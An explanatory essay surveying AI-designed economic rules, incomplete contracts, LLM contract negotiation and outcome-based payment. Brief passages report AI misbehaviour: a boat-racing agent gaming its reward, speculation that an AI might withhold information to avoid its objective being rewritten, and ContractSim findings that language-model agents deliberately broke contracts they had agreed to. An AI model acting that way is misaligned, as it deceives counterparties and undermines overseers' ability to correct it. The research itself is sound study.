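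Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the other three have 2 each and put in everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Payout to the rich player | Payout to each poorer player | Rich player's total | Rich player's total after contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

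Only the libertarian rule makes it worthwhile for the rich player to contribute, but it leaves the others with little. Real players mostly responded as one would expect from the table. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon contributed more, but the rich player did not.

To find a more popular rule, the researchers recorded thousands of people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they contributed and voted. A second program then used reinforcement learning to design a payout rule that won as many of these simulated votes as possible. New groups of people tried the rule, and the researchers used their behaviour to improve the imitations, then repeated the process.

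In the final tests, people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again for money. Each rule's chance of being used equaled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Rival to the learned rule | Vote for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
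| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated rational players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The liberal egalitarian rule was the strongest of the three baselines. When starting coins were most unequal, the learned rule got 47.4% of the vote against it, which is not reliably different from an even split. The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They tended to reward poorer players too little for giving most of what they had. The learned rule beat the referees, which is impressive for such a simple program, although it had learned from far more games than they had.

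The learned rule is fairly easy to describe because the researchers gave the program no memory of earlier rounds. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, it mainly rewards players according to the share of their starting coins they contribute. But it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It therefore helps people who start with less and penalizes free riders, two policies that political parties seldom offer together.

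### What a majority can do to a minority

Three of the four players usually started with less, so a rule that took everything from the rich player might win the vote. The rule trained on simulated rational players did roughly that when starting coins were unequal, and paid out mainly to the three poorer players, but it still lost the vote. Real rich players quickly stopped contributing, so the fund shrank and the poorer players also ended up worse off.

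This is encouraging, but the rich player was protected by having something the majority needed, and many minorities have nothing similar to withhold. If the marketplace's users voted on how to share computing hours, a student who adds almost nothing to the pool would gain nothing by threatening to leave, and a learned rule could win more votes by giving the student nothing. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protection for minorities to the objective, much as constitutions protect them. Someone would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly, which votes alone cannot settle.

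The voters were also people in the UK and the US who do paid tasks online. Tacchetti and colleagues note that choosing whom to ask is part of choosing the objective, and that training on votes leaves out the deliberation and representation that democracies rely on. Koster and colleagues present their method as a way to develop policies, with elected officials then deciding whether to use them.

### A simpler rule that people preferred

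*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up experiment with a harder game, in which a pool of 200 units can run out. In each round, a rule hands out units from the pool to four players, who decide how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200. This time the program aimed to maximise the players' combined payoff rather than their votes. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*.

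Equal sharing usually emptied the pool, because players kept what they received. Sharing in proportion to what each player had just returned kept the pool going more often, but anyone who once returned nothing received nothing from then on and so had nothing to return. After forty rounds, 60% of these games were still running, none with all four players. The learned rule kept 65% of games going, and all four players were still active in 55% of those. When players returned too little, the rule cut them off, usually for one to five rounds, and then gave them a generous share to draw them back in.

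The researchers studied the learned rule and wrote a simple imitation of it. A fraction *w* of the pool goes out in equal shares and the rest in proportion to what players returned in the last round, with

$$w = \left(\frac{\text{pool}}{200}\right)^{22}.$$

When the pool is full, everyone gets the same amount. When resources are scarcer, the group mostly rewards contributors, sharing only about 10% equally at 180 units and almost nothing equally at 100.

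The simple rule produced about as much for the players as the original program and divided it more equally. A retrained program later earned players somewhat more, but it too left more inequality than the simple rule. Players still clearly preferred the simple rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. This may be the field's most useful result for anyone who wants a rule that people will accept, although the program was valuable as a source of ideas.

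Tacchetti and colleagues also describe HCMD-zero, a method that needs no hand-written baselines. It starts with a random rule, has people vote between two versions of it, trains a better rule on those votes, and repeats. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong human-designed rules. The basic finding of Democratic AI therefore seems to hold, at least within this family of games. The support is not very independent, though, because all nine of the review's authors had worked on the AI Economist, Democratic AI or the follow-up. In 2025 they judged that the research was still largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

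### Language models as rule designers

More recent work uses a language model as the designer, which can propose a rule in words, read the results and revise it. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used one to propose tax rates for up to a hundred simulated workers. The workers were also language models, with invented biographies and skills that matched US census data. One played a 32-year-old technology founder who saw higher taxes as a punishment for success.

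The language model's taxes raised the chosen measure of welfare by 93% compared with US federal rates. The paper's abstract reports gains over the Saez approach, but a version of that approach tuned to the simulation raised welfare by 114%. The tuning started from the language model's solution, so the two methods may work best together. In *TaxAgent* (2025), by contrast, a language model outperformed the Saez formula and two other tax systems. Both results come from simulated economies, and Karten and colleagues used a single small model from 2024, so neither settles which approach is better. A current model would probably propose better taxes, but its proposals would still depend on the welfare measure and the simulated workers.

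Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner each year. With three workers, two of them kept electing each other, though nobody had instructed them to form an alliance, and the third ended up about 25% worse off than they were. With a hundred workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell depending on how good the winner's taxes were. The three-worker result illustrates a danger of majority rule when the minority has no leverage, but it comes from only one simulated run.

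Language models can also write rules as short programs that people can read. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026), a model writes hospital policies in a restricted programming language. Simulated hospitals and doctors respond in their own interest, and an evaluator scores the outcome subject to limits on safety, access to care and distortion. The model then revises the policies that scored well. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) applies a similar search to rules of behaviour for groups of AI agents. Every candidate rule is readable from the start, which is an improvement on the pool game, where researchers had to work out by hand what a neural network was doing before they could write a readable version. A reader can spot a clause that shuts out small clinics, but may still not foresee how hospitals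 will respond to it.

### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

All these methods test rules on simulated participants, and the quality of the simulations varies a lot. The simulations in the pool game were very good. Networks trained on thousands of real decisions predicted how new groups would behave, including under the simple rule, which was not in their training data.

Language models that imitate people are much less reliable. *General Social Agents* (2025) compares them with human participants in six games where one player chooses between two ways of dividing money with another. In five of the games, people split fairly evenly between the two options, while the language models chose the same option almost every time. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports that many models reject insultingly low offers, as people do, unless they are instructed to maximise their own gain.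 It also finds that the resemblance to people depends on the model and the prompt. A tax designer who relied on workers simulated this way could end up with taxes suited to the model's behaviour rather than to people's.

Better data would help, but Tacchetti and colleagues point out that designing a good rule requires knowing how people would behave under it, which nobody can observe until the rule exists. Repeated rounds of testing reduce this problem, though they are less useful for predicting sudden shifts, such as when enough people join a network that everyone else wants to join too.

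Because many of the marketplace's participants are AI agents, its operator could test a rule on copies of the actual agents instead of imitations of people, as long as their owners agreed. The copies would go out of date whenever an owner changed an agent's model or instructions. The tests would also show only how the agents behave, so the operator would still need to find out whether the people they act for were better off.

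Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their behaviour will train a rule may change it to influence the result, and agents also make this problem worse. Suppose the operator announces a month of data collection before it designs a rule for sharing a common pool of computing hours. The advertising firm could have its agent contribute only when the payout is very generous. The program would learn that the firm needs generous payouts to contribute, and would design a rule that provides them.

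## What contracts leave out and how the gaps are filled

A rule for sharing computing hours applies to everyone in the marketplace, but a contract binds only its parties. Suppose the advertising firm has agreed to give up 20 hours for 50 credits whenever the hospital declares an emergency. A month later, the hospital declares an emergency to run a staff drill. The firm objects, and nothing in the contract covers drills.

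A complete contract would cover drills and everything else that could happen, and its payments would always make it in the firm's interest to do what the hospital wanted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this ideal to an AI system whose objective matches what people want in every situation, and argue that contracts and AI objectives fall short for many of the same reasons. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

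### Why contracts have gaps

The table applies their main reasons to the hospital's contract and to an AI system.

| Reason for the gap | In the hospital's contract | In an AI system's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | Neither side imagined a drill | The designer overlooks a harmful side effect |
| Covering it costs too much | Listing forty kinds of emergency would cost more than the hours are worth | Engineers stop adding special cases |
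| No enforcer could check it | Only the hospital knows how urgent a job was | Nobody knows how to train a system for that goal |
| The parties plan to fill it later | They expect to renegotiate, or to let a judge decide | The designer expects to revise the objective after release |
| Someone gains from the gap | The firm keeps quiet about an outage it expects in March | The designer hides some data so that the system learns more general lessons |

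OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to race. The program learned to go in circles, hitting the targets that gave points, and never finished the course. More careful design would have prevented this failure, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors in general as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Some gaps are sensible. If the hospital will know much more about its needs in six months, a short contract with a date for renegotiation could be better than a detailed one today. But the old contract sets the terms for bargaining over the new one, so a hospital that has paid for daytime hours and then finds it needs night hours may have to pay the firm to agree to the change. Parties leave other gaps deliberately because paying for what is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that is harder to measure.

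The comparison with AI is weakest for strategic gaps, since designers do not bargain with a machine over its objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that a powerful system might someday withhold information to stop people from rewriting its objective. Trading agents need no analogy because they negotiate real contracts with one another, and the firm's agent has the same reason as a human negotiator to keep quiet about March.

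### Giving someone the right to decide

When a contract cannot specify what will happen, it can still specify who decides. In the 1980s the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore analysed ownership as the right to decide how an asset is used in situations the contract does not cover. On this view, ownership should go to the party whose choices outside the contract matter most to the joint result.

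Suppose a data company and the hospital build a medical data set together. The company could put 18 credits of effort into cleaning the data, which would add 30 credits of value. The hospital could put 6 into labelling, which would add 10. No enforcer can measure either effort, so a contract cannot require it. Suppose also that whichever party owns the data set keeps all the value its own effort adds, while the other has to bargain for access and gets half of the value its effort adds.

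If the hospital owns the data set, it does the labelling for a net gain of 4. The company does no cleaning, because it would spend 18 to get 15. If the company owns the data set, it does the cleaning for a net gain of 12, and the hospital does no labelling. The company should therefore own the data set, although a complete contract would have secured both gains, for a total of 16. The calculation leaves out the patients whose records are in the data set. They have no share in its value, and either owner would have a reason to protect their privacy only where doing so protects its own profit.

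For an AI system, the equivalent of ownership is a reward that depends on the whole activity rather than one task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a program for tagging photographs on a social network might also earn rewards for the size of the network or its advertising revenue, and lose them for bad publicity. When Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, it probably hurt the company on all these measures. The suggestion is somewhat circular, because the original problem is how to include everything the owner cares about in the reward. The system would also be penalized for insulting people only to the extent that the insult harms the company.

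Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed in 1997 that an agent has less reason to investigate a decision if a well-informed principal may overrule it, so a principal can sometimes get better work by staying ignorant. This complicates human oversight of AI agents, because people need to know quite a lot to intervene sensibly.

### The box-carrier and the vase

Lawyers have a different remedy, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain with an example from AI safety research. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. One day a vase is in its path. Its reward doesn't depend on what happens to the vase, so the robot knocks it over.

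A person paid by the box to carry boxes will walk around a vase in the way, even if the written contract does not mention vases. The written agreement is only part of the contract. Law and custom add implied terms, which are unwritten obligations such as taking care of the employer's property. A worker who carelessly breaks the vase might have to pay for it, might lose the job or might feel ashamed. Implied terms also protect the worker, who does not have to finish the job if the employer locks the door.

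Courts have enforced unstated terms for well over a century, and Arbel and Hoffman (2026) recount several examples in *Generative Gap Filling*. In 1889 an English court held that a contract to rent a wharf included a duty to take reasonable care that the berth was safe, since the deal made no sense otherwise. Under a later English test, a court adds a missing term if both sides would have replied, with some irritation, "Oh, of course!" had a bystander suggested it during the negotiations. In 1917 New York's highest court held that a man with the exclusive right to market a fashion designer's work owed her reasonable efforts, although he had never promised to do anything, because her income depended on them.

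The bystander test would not settle the dispute over drills. The hospital would say that of course they count, because an emergency plan nobody has practised is useless, and the firm would be just as sure that they don't.

### Why not build the norms in?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a designer can't avoid all this by giving the robot its community's norms directly. They call that "as impossible a task as writing a complete contract", because norms depend so heavily on context. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, but it may be wrong if the vase is also sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery.

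Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI agent must, like people, predict what the community would condemn and count that condemnation against an action. Between the ages of two and three, children begin to understand that rules depend on context. When people are unsure what would be condemned, they can ask a lawyer or go to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether AI agents will need specialised institutions for this purpose.

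This seems right about the vase, but it moves much of the burden to institutions that may disagree or have no answer. Courts sometimes leave a gap open on purpose. A year before it filled the gap in the fashion designer's contract, the same New York court refused to enforce a promise of a "fair share" of profits because the phrase was too vague. Judges also differ for bad reasons. Arbel and Hoffman cite an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn in which American federal judges read the same case file, except for a legally irrelevant change to the defendant's identity. That change moved the rate at which they upheld the decision by 45 percentage points.

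Sometimes it is unclear which community to consult. In a Florida case from 1967, an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel disagreed over whether his Passover engagement required the hotel to hold a second Seder, the ritual meal. Orthodox and Reform Jews have different customs on this point. An agent that could predict both communities' reactions perfectly would still have to choose between them.

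In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), including Hadfield, extend the contract argument to language models but warn against taking it too literally. A contract suggests an agreement between two identifiable parties with one gap to fill, whereas a model serves many groups whose norms conflict. Stańczak and colleagues would rather ask who takes part in setting the model's objectives, and give the people it affects a continuing say. That is a better question than how to complete the contract, but answering it would require another institution, which someone would have to design and pay for.

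Speed and scale make these gaps harder to fill when AI agents trade with each other. Nobody will go to court over a one-cent purchase, and many of the things agents sell have no established customs. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that buys a translation from another may resell it to a hundred more.

### How agents make and keep contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask that an agent predict that a community would condemn breaking a vase or a promise, and count that against breaking them when it decides what to do. The prediction is probably the easier half, since current language models were trained on a great deal of text about both. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) provide some evidence on the second half, in the case of promises, in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. They built a simulation called ContractSim, in which two language models negotiate a supply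 contract in ordinary English and then carry it out.

In the main version, a caterer makes pizza, pasta and soup for a customer who has $200. The two have up to 50 rounds of messages to agree on prices, deliveries and payments. Six payment weeks then alternate with five production weeks, and the two sides cannot renegotiate or send messages. In the most uncertain settings, the price of mozzarella can triple, as little as half of an ingredient order may arrive, and some of the stock spoils. Only the caterer knows the odds. Either side can break the contract, unlike a smart contract, which is a program that carries out an agreement automatically.

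Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles in every pairing, across six settings that varied in uncertainty and in the sums at stake. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. Gemini 3.6 Flash, in a separate role, then translated each contract into formal terms. This let the researchers calculate the probability that the caterer could keep the contract, and what each side could expect to gain if both tried to keep it.

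Without uncertainty, the models' contracts were close to the best possible, but under high uncertainty they were much worse. In one of the two most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that on average left both sides better off than no deal. In the other, seven did. Across all settings, about 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal. When acting as caterers, the models turned down a better deal than the one they finally accepted in 14% to 32% of negotiations, depending on the model.

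A simple bargaining program did better than the models. It starts with an ambitious target, lowers the target as the deadline approaches, and accepts any offer that meets it. Otherwise it proposes a random variation on the other side's last offer. The comparison favors the program somewhat, because it compares the program's best results over many runs with the models' averages. Still, the program's lead grew with uncertainty, where one would hope that an agent able to write any clause would have the advantage.

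None of the models' contracts provided for a bad week, for example by letting the caterer replace a missing pizza with two portions of pasta or make up a shortfall the following week. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain gaps in contracts partly by the effort of thinking and drafting, but the language models left gaps even though that effort should be tiny for them.

Sajja and Zimmermann tested how well the models keep contracts by giving them 180 ready-made ones. In the most informative games, the other side was a program that follows the contract until its partner breaks it. The table gives the share of games in which each player broke the contract without provocation.

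| | As customer | As caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |
| Program that keeps its word | 0% | 3% |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. It ended up with an average of $366 in unspent money and food value, compared with $344 for the program that honors its contracts. The models kept breaking contracts even when an honest caterer had a 95% chance of fulfilling them, so difficulty does not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' breaches as deliberate. One Claude Opus 5 caterer delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, and then stopped.

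These figures are less damning than they look, because the instructions told the models to maximise their own gains, the relationship ended after eleven weeks, and the only penalty for cheating was that the other side might stop cooperating. A perfectly selfish human customer would also keep the last payment. When the other side never performed at all, the models nearly always stopped cooperating, although Claude Opus 5 as a caterer lost almost $20 on average before it did. But the conditions are realistic. Principals commonly tell an agent just to get the best result, and many of the marketplace's deals would be between strangers who never meet again.

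Sajja and Zimmermann then added instructions to the prompts. Two had the largest effect, reducing unprovoked breaches to between 3% and 13% of games. One told the models to avoid "unilaterally violating the contract" and to plan ahead. The other described the game as repeated and said that they might lose future contracts with the same partner if they breached. This warning worked even though it was only a sentence in the prompt, but in a real market, agents or their principals would eventually notice if the future business never came.

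The models earned less when they kept their word. With both instructions, the customers' results fell towards those of the honest program, mostly because they lost the proceeds of cheating. The caterers' results fell well below the honest program's, which suggests that they were not very good at running a kitchen honestly. When advised to consider contingency clauses, the models wrote some, but these did little to make the contracts easier to keep. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the caterer with a hotel cleaner or a supplier of AI computing, although only the wording of the game had changed.

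The costs give principals a reason to leave the instructions out. A hospital might include them on principle, but a firm that competes on price would be tempted not to. Sajja and Zimmermann conclude that reliable contracts between agents will probably need real incentives from institutions. A penalty from the marketplace's operator would be one such incentive.

### Letting a language model fill the gap

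Institutions must also work out what a contract requires before they can punish anyone for breaking it. Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts use language models as evidence of what the parties would have agreed. Legal scholars have long assumed that when a contract doesn't address a problem, the rest of its text gives little guidance, so judges fall back on custom, policy or their own preferences.

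To test that assumption, they took three real contracts, hid one clause of each, and asked readers to predict its effect. One was a rapper's booking agreement for a European tour. Readers had to decide whether the agency still earns its commission if the rapper is injured in a fall and the show is cancelled. The hidden clause gave the agency its full commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. With four possible answers, guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

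The 465 participating members of the public were right 55% of the time, and the 48 lawyers and judges about 59%. Six language models, each run 20 times, were right 88% of the time. The models were weaker on details. In a dispute over unwanted bottles, they often worked out that the buyer had to pay for them, but then always chose the wrong price, one that appeared prominently elsewhere in the contract.

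Much of the models' success came from knowing what such contracts usually contain. When Arbel and Hoffman withheld the contract and gave only its title, accuracy fell to 68%, still well above chance. When they rewrote the contracts to favour the opposite side, it fell to 60%. They repeated the main test on 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed in 2026, and the models again did well, with 87% accuracy. But accuracy was about 94% when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule and about 60% when it didn't. A model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual, so the exact figures are uncertain.

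That difference matters when parties want to put a social value into a contract. Suppose the advertising firm agreed to help the hospital partly out of public spirit, and accepted less than its hours were worth. A language model that fills gaps mainly from ordinary commercial practice may read the deal as a normal sale and excuse the firm from drills. The more unusual a value is, the more fully the parties should write it down. Consulting several models helps only partly, because they tend to make the same mistakes. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and each of those contracts seems to have reversed a conventional rule.

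Arbel and Hoffman propose that each side submit a model's prediction and disclose the model, its version, the prompt and the settings. The other side could run its own. The judge would still decide, weighing these predictions with the other evidence and giving reasons. To prevent shopping for a favourable model after a dispute arises, the parties could name one in what Arbel and Hoffman call a choice-of-model clause, just as contracts already name the governing law.

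Such a clause would also change what the parties' silence about a term means. Parties who know which model will fill the gaps can run the contract through it before signing. If both like the prediction, their silence amounts to consent. But the firm's agent might see that the model would include drills, dislike that, and say nothing for fear of losing the sale. The model's prediction can't settle whether signing under those conditions counts as agreement, so a judge would have to decide.

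Critics of the wider project doubt that anyone can check a model's reading of a contract. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein argue that there is no accessible record of the correct legal meaning to compare it with. Hiding a real clause and asking the model to recover it is a clever answer, because the researchers know what the parties wrote. But this test covers only points on which the parties agreed. If they left a term vague because they could not settle it, the researchers have no clause to compare with the model's answer.

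### Contracts that no person wrote

Using a model to predict a missing clause from the rest of a contract depends on people having made the bargain. When two firms negotiate, one may concede on price in return for a stricter rule on cancellation, so each clause carries information about the others. Arbel and Hoffman doubt that this will hold for contracts between AI agents. A model might predict the missing clause just as accurately, but the prediction would no longer be evidence of what any person intended. Agency law can make a principal responsible for a deal its agent made, but it offers little help in determining what the principal meant by a clause the principal never read.

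Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts might look instead at the instructions the principals gave their agents. This would help in some disputes. But the hospital may have told its agent only to secure emergency capacity for less than 60 credits each time, and the firm may have told its agent to sell spare hours at a profit. Neither instruction would show whether the firm must give up its hours for a drill.

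The marketplace could instead publish default terms for contracts that leave a point open, as American law supplies a reasonable price when a contract for goods has none. A default does not depend on anyone's intentions, and it can give one side a reason to disclose information it would rather withhold. If sellers must pay for any outage they did not mention, the firm has a reason to say in advance that its computers will be down in March. Lawyers call this a penalty default. However, the parties can agree to remove a default, so one that protected the student's place in the queue would last only until the hospital's agent and the firm's agent both found it profitable to drop it.

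## Paying suppliers for outcomes people value

A contract with no gaps can still pay for the wrong thing. A gym collects its monthly fee whether or not its members get fitter, and it may prefer members who pay but stay at home. An outcome-based contract pays for results rather than hours, units or subscriptions, so a gym with such a contract would earn more when its members' health improved. These contracts are common in a few industries but rare in everyday consumer services.

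In June 2025, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* proposed using AI to spread outcome-based payment. The institute, a non-profit research group co-founded by Joe Edelman, also developed the moral graph. Its market intermediary is an AI system that pools many consumers, learns what they value, and pays suppliers on their behalf according to the benefit each supplier delivers.

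### Four market failures

The institute blames four failures for moving markets away from what people want. First, contracts are incomplete, and checking whether a service improved someone's life has been so expensive that suppliers charge for things they can count. Second, bargaining power is unequal, because a large supplier writes one standard contract that millions of customers can only take or leave. Third, contracts ignore externalities, such as people enjoying a concert more when their friends enjoy it too. Fourth, suppliers know more than customers about what their products do, and they control the measurement dashboards, which mostly track growth.

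Giving everyone a personal AI agent would not solve the bargaining problem. The institute points out that Google has no reason to manage a billion different contracts worth $20 each. Ten thousand customers who negotiate together are more like a corporate client. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Edelman imagines an intermediary that bundles 10,000 people who use Claude for learning or personal growth. It would offer Anthropic more than the usual price if those people made progress and less if they didn't, and Anthropic could handle the offer through its normal business sales process.

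Some theory supports pooling. *Market Design for AI* (2026) models creators whose content a powerful AI company wants to use. In the model, they invest too little in original work even when bargaining costs nothing, but an intermediary that negotiates for many creators at once could solve the problem. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) similarly predicts that if a few companies come to dominate AI, only buyers with market power will get outcome-based prices.

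### How it would work for car repair

The institute explains the design with car repair, where the mechanic usually knows far more than the customer. The intermediary has five parts.

An *assessor* asks drivers what they want and later checks whether they got it, using interviews or data on how the car performs. One driver may want the car to last, another may care how it looks, and others may value learning how it works. A *bundler* groups drivers who have the same model or similar needs and looks for shops that specialise in that model or those needs.

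A *contract builder* then sets a floor price and a ceiling price. Suppose a shop receives the ceiling if the repair lasts six months and the floor if it doesn't. The invented figures below compare three possible offers.

| Offer | Floor | Ceiling | Average pay if 60% of repairs last | Average pay if 90% last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat price | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Narrow spread | $280 | $320 | $304 | $316 |
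| Wide spread | $200 | $360 | $296 | $344 |

If a better part costs the shop $40 and raises the share of lasting repairs from 60% to 90%, fitting it brings in nothing extra at the flat price, $12 under the narrow spread and $48 under the wide one, so the part is worth fitting only under the wide spread. A shop's choice of spread also indicates how often its repairs last, because a shop at 90% earns more from the wide spread and a shop at 60% earns more from the narrow one.

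The *central mechanism* assigns each group of drivers to shops based on the shops' bids, the confidence those bids signal, and the shops' past results. The institute hopes this will encourage truthful bidding, but it gives no formula. In the example, a shop at 60% loses only $8 per car by offering the wide spread. It might accept that loss to look confident and win more customers, at least until it has built up a bad record.

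The last part is *financing*. A shop with a wide spread waits six months to learn whether it will receive the other $160, so the intermediary would lend it money or insure it. A loan preserves the shop's incentive to buy the better part, but insurance that replaced the whole $160 after a failed repair would remove it. The insurance must therefore be partial or cost more as the shop's failures increase. The institute suggests premiums that vary with the assessed benefit.

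### Where outcome-based contracts already exist

Airlines buy maintenance under "power-by-the-hour" agreements, which pay for aircraft that can fly when scheduled. Some health insurers tie payments to the health of patients or whole populations. Cloud computing companies sign agreements that link payment to uptime, the share of time a service is running.

The institute draws three conditions from these cases. People must be able to quantify the benefit, assessment must be cheap relative to what is at stake, and neither side can have a decisive information advantage. Aircraft maintenance meets these conditions well, since flight hours are easy to count and counting them costs little compared with running an airline.

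The other two cases, health care and cloud computing, are less clear examples of paying for outcomes. Health researchers can count quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by how healthy it is. But the institute also includes capitation, which pays a provider a fixed sum per patient. This removes the reward for unnecessary treatment but can also reward skipping necessary treatment. In cloud computing, the institute says that providers' better information pushes the market towards charging by metered use. It gives no figures on whether patients became healthier under any of these contracts, so its cases show that such contracts can be run, but not how much good they do.

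So far, AI services don't fit the conditions for payment by results well. Providers usually charge by subscription or by the token, a small chunk of text, according to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026). A user who receives a bad answer can't tell whether it was bad luck or the provider had quietly switched to a cheaper model, a problem that *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) analyses. Some sellers are nevertheless promoting payment by results. Amazon's 2026 guidance, according to *Teaming Up with AI*, suggests paying one amount for each candidate a recruitment system screens successfully and another for each hire.

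*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) estimates how paying for outcomes instead of tokens might affect a company whose employees produce work with AI. Under token billing, the company loses money because too many defects get through. Under outcome-based payment, the AI provider and the employees receive a share of verified value, and employees are fined for defects, so they hold back doubtful work. The company receives less work but makes a small profit. The figures are hypothetical and depend on an inspection that gives a reliable probability that each piece of work is correct.

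The institute expects powerful AI to provide that kind of inspection even for qualitative results, by interviewing people cheaply and acting as a neutral third party. This may be right, since interviewing thousands of people is now affordable. But AI-based evaluation is still noisy, and interviews are useful only if the answers reflect how much people benefited.

### Why a weaker incentive can be better

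Even a perfectly accurate measure can do harm if it covers only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the classic explanation, in which an agent divides its attention between two tasks and the principal can measure only one. In the car example, the intermediary might be able to measure whether repairs last but not whether the mechanic gives honest, patient advice.

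Let $v_m$ be what an extra hour on lasting repairs is worth to drivers, and $v_u$ what an hour of advice is worth. For each extra hour on repairs, the mechanic gives up $d$ hours of advice. If the intermediary measures repairs perfectly and cannot measure advice at all, the best reward for an extra hour of repairs is

$$v_m - d\,v_u.$$

Suppose an hour of repairs is worth $60, an hour of advice is worth $50, and each extra hour of repairs displaces half an hour of advice. The extra hour brings drivers $60 but costs them $25 in lost advice, so the best reward is $35. If it displaces a full hour, the best reward falls to $10. If it displaces a full hour and advice is worth $80 an hour, the formula gives −$20, and paying for lasting repairs does more harm than good. Doing one task can also improve the other. A mechanic who explains a fault may diagnose it better, in which case $d$ is negative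 and the reward should exceed $60.

A noisy measure further weakens the case for a strong reward, because a cautious mechanic wants compensation for unpredictable pay. But Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Their example is a contractor renovating a house. If the job is worthless without care and courtesy, and the contractor minds only the total time spent, any bonus for finishing on time draws all of the contractor's attention away from care. This may explain why home renovation contracts rarely include such bonuses, even though delays are frequent and miserable. The bonuses are more common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

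Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on American electronics companies, some of which employed their own salespeople while others used independent agents on commission. The best predictor of a company employing its own salespeople was how hard it was to measure each person's sales.

The fixed wage works only because the model assumes people will do some work willingly. A good mechanic probably fits that assumption. A company that sells an AI assistant for a flat fee may not, because it saves money every time it sends a customer to a cheaper AI model. So "pay less for what you can measure" is better advice for hiring professionals who take pride in their work than for buying from a supplier that will cut whatever nobody checks.

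Another remedy is to separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports giving one person the easily measured work, with strong incentives, and another person the rest. The intermediary could pay a repair shop by results and an independent adviser a flat fee.

### Gaming the measure

Suppliers can also improve the measured result without doing any useful work. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how the bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch managers for selling additional products to customers. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million but led to $185 million in penalties and much greater damage to its reputation.

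Something similar happened in public education after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 tied incentives to test scores. An investigation in Atlanta found cheating on the 2009 tests at 44 of 56 schools, with 178 teachers and principals correcting students' answers. Holmström thinks the debate over teacher incentives is now less about cheating than about teaching to the test, which is a more ordinary problem.

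These cases are a serious warning for the intermediary, because a fake account or a corrected exam is easier to detect than an insincere report of personal growth. The institute already worries that repair shops will bribe customers for good reviews.

A better payment formula would prevent some gaming. Holmström describes salespeople who move sales into the next month once they have hit their target, or once they can no longer reach it. The six-month rule for car repairs has the same weakness, because it gives a shop no reason to fit a part that lasts two years instead of seven months. Paying a little for every month the car runs would be harder to exploit, though the shop would wait longer for its money.

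### When the result depends on the customer

A reader of the institute's proposal objected that a gym cannot make its members turn up, train properly or live healthily. A mechanic can also do excellent work and still lose $160 because the driver never checks the oil. Shops would then have a reason to avoid careless drivers, and health providers paid for good outcomes would have a reason to avoid the sickest patients.

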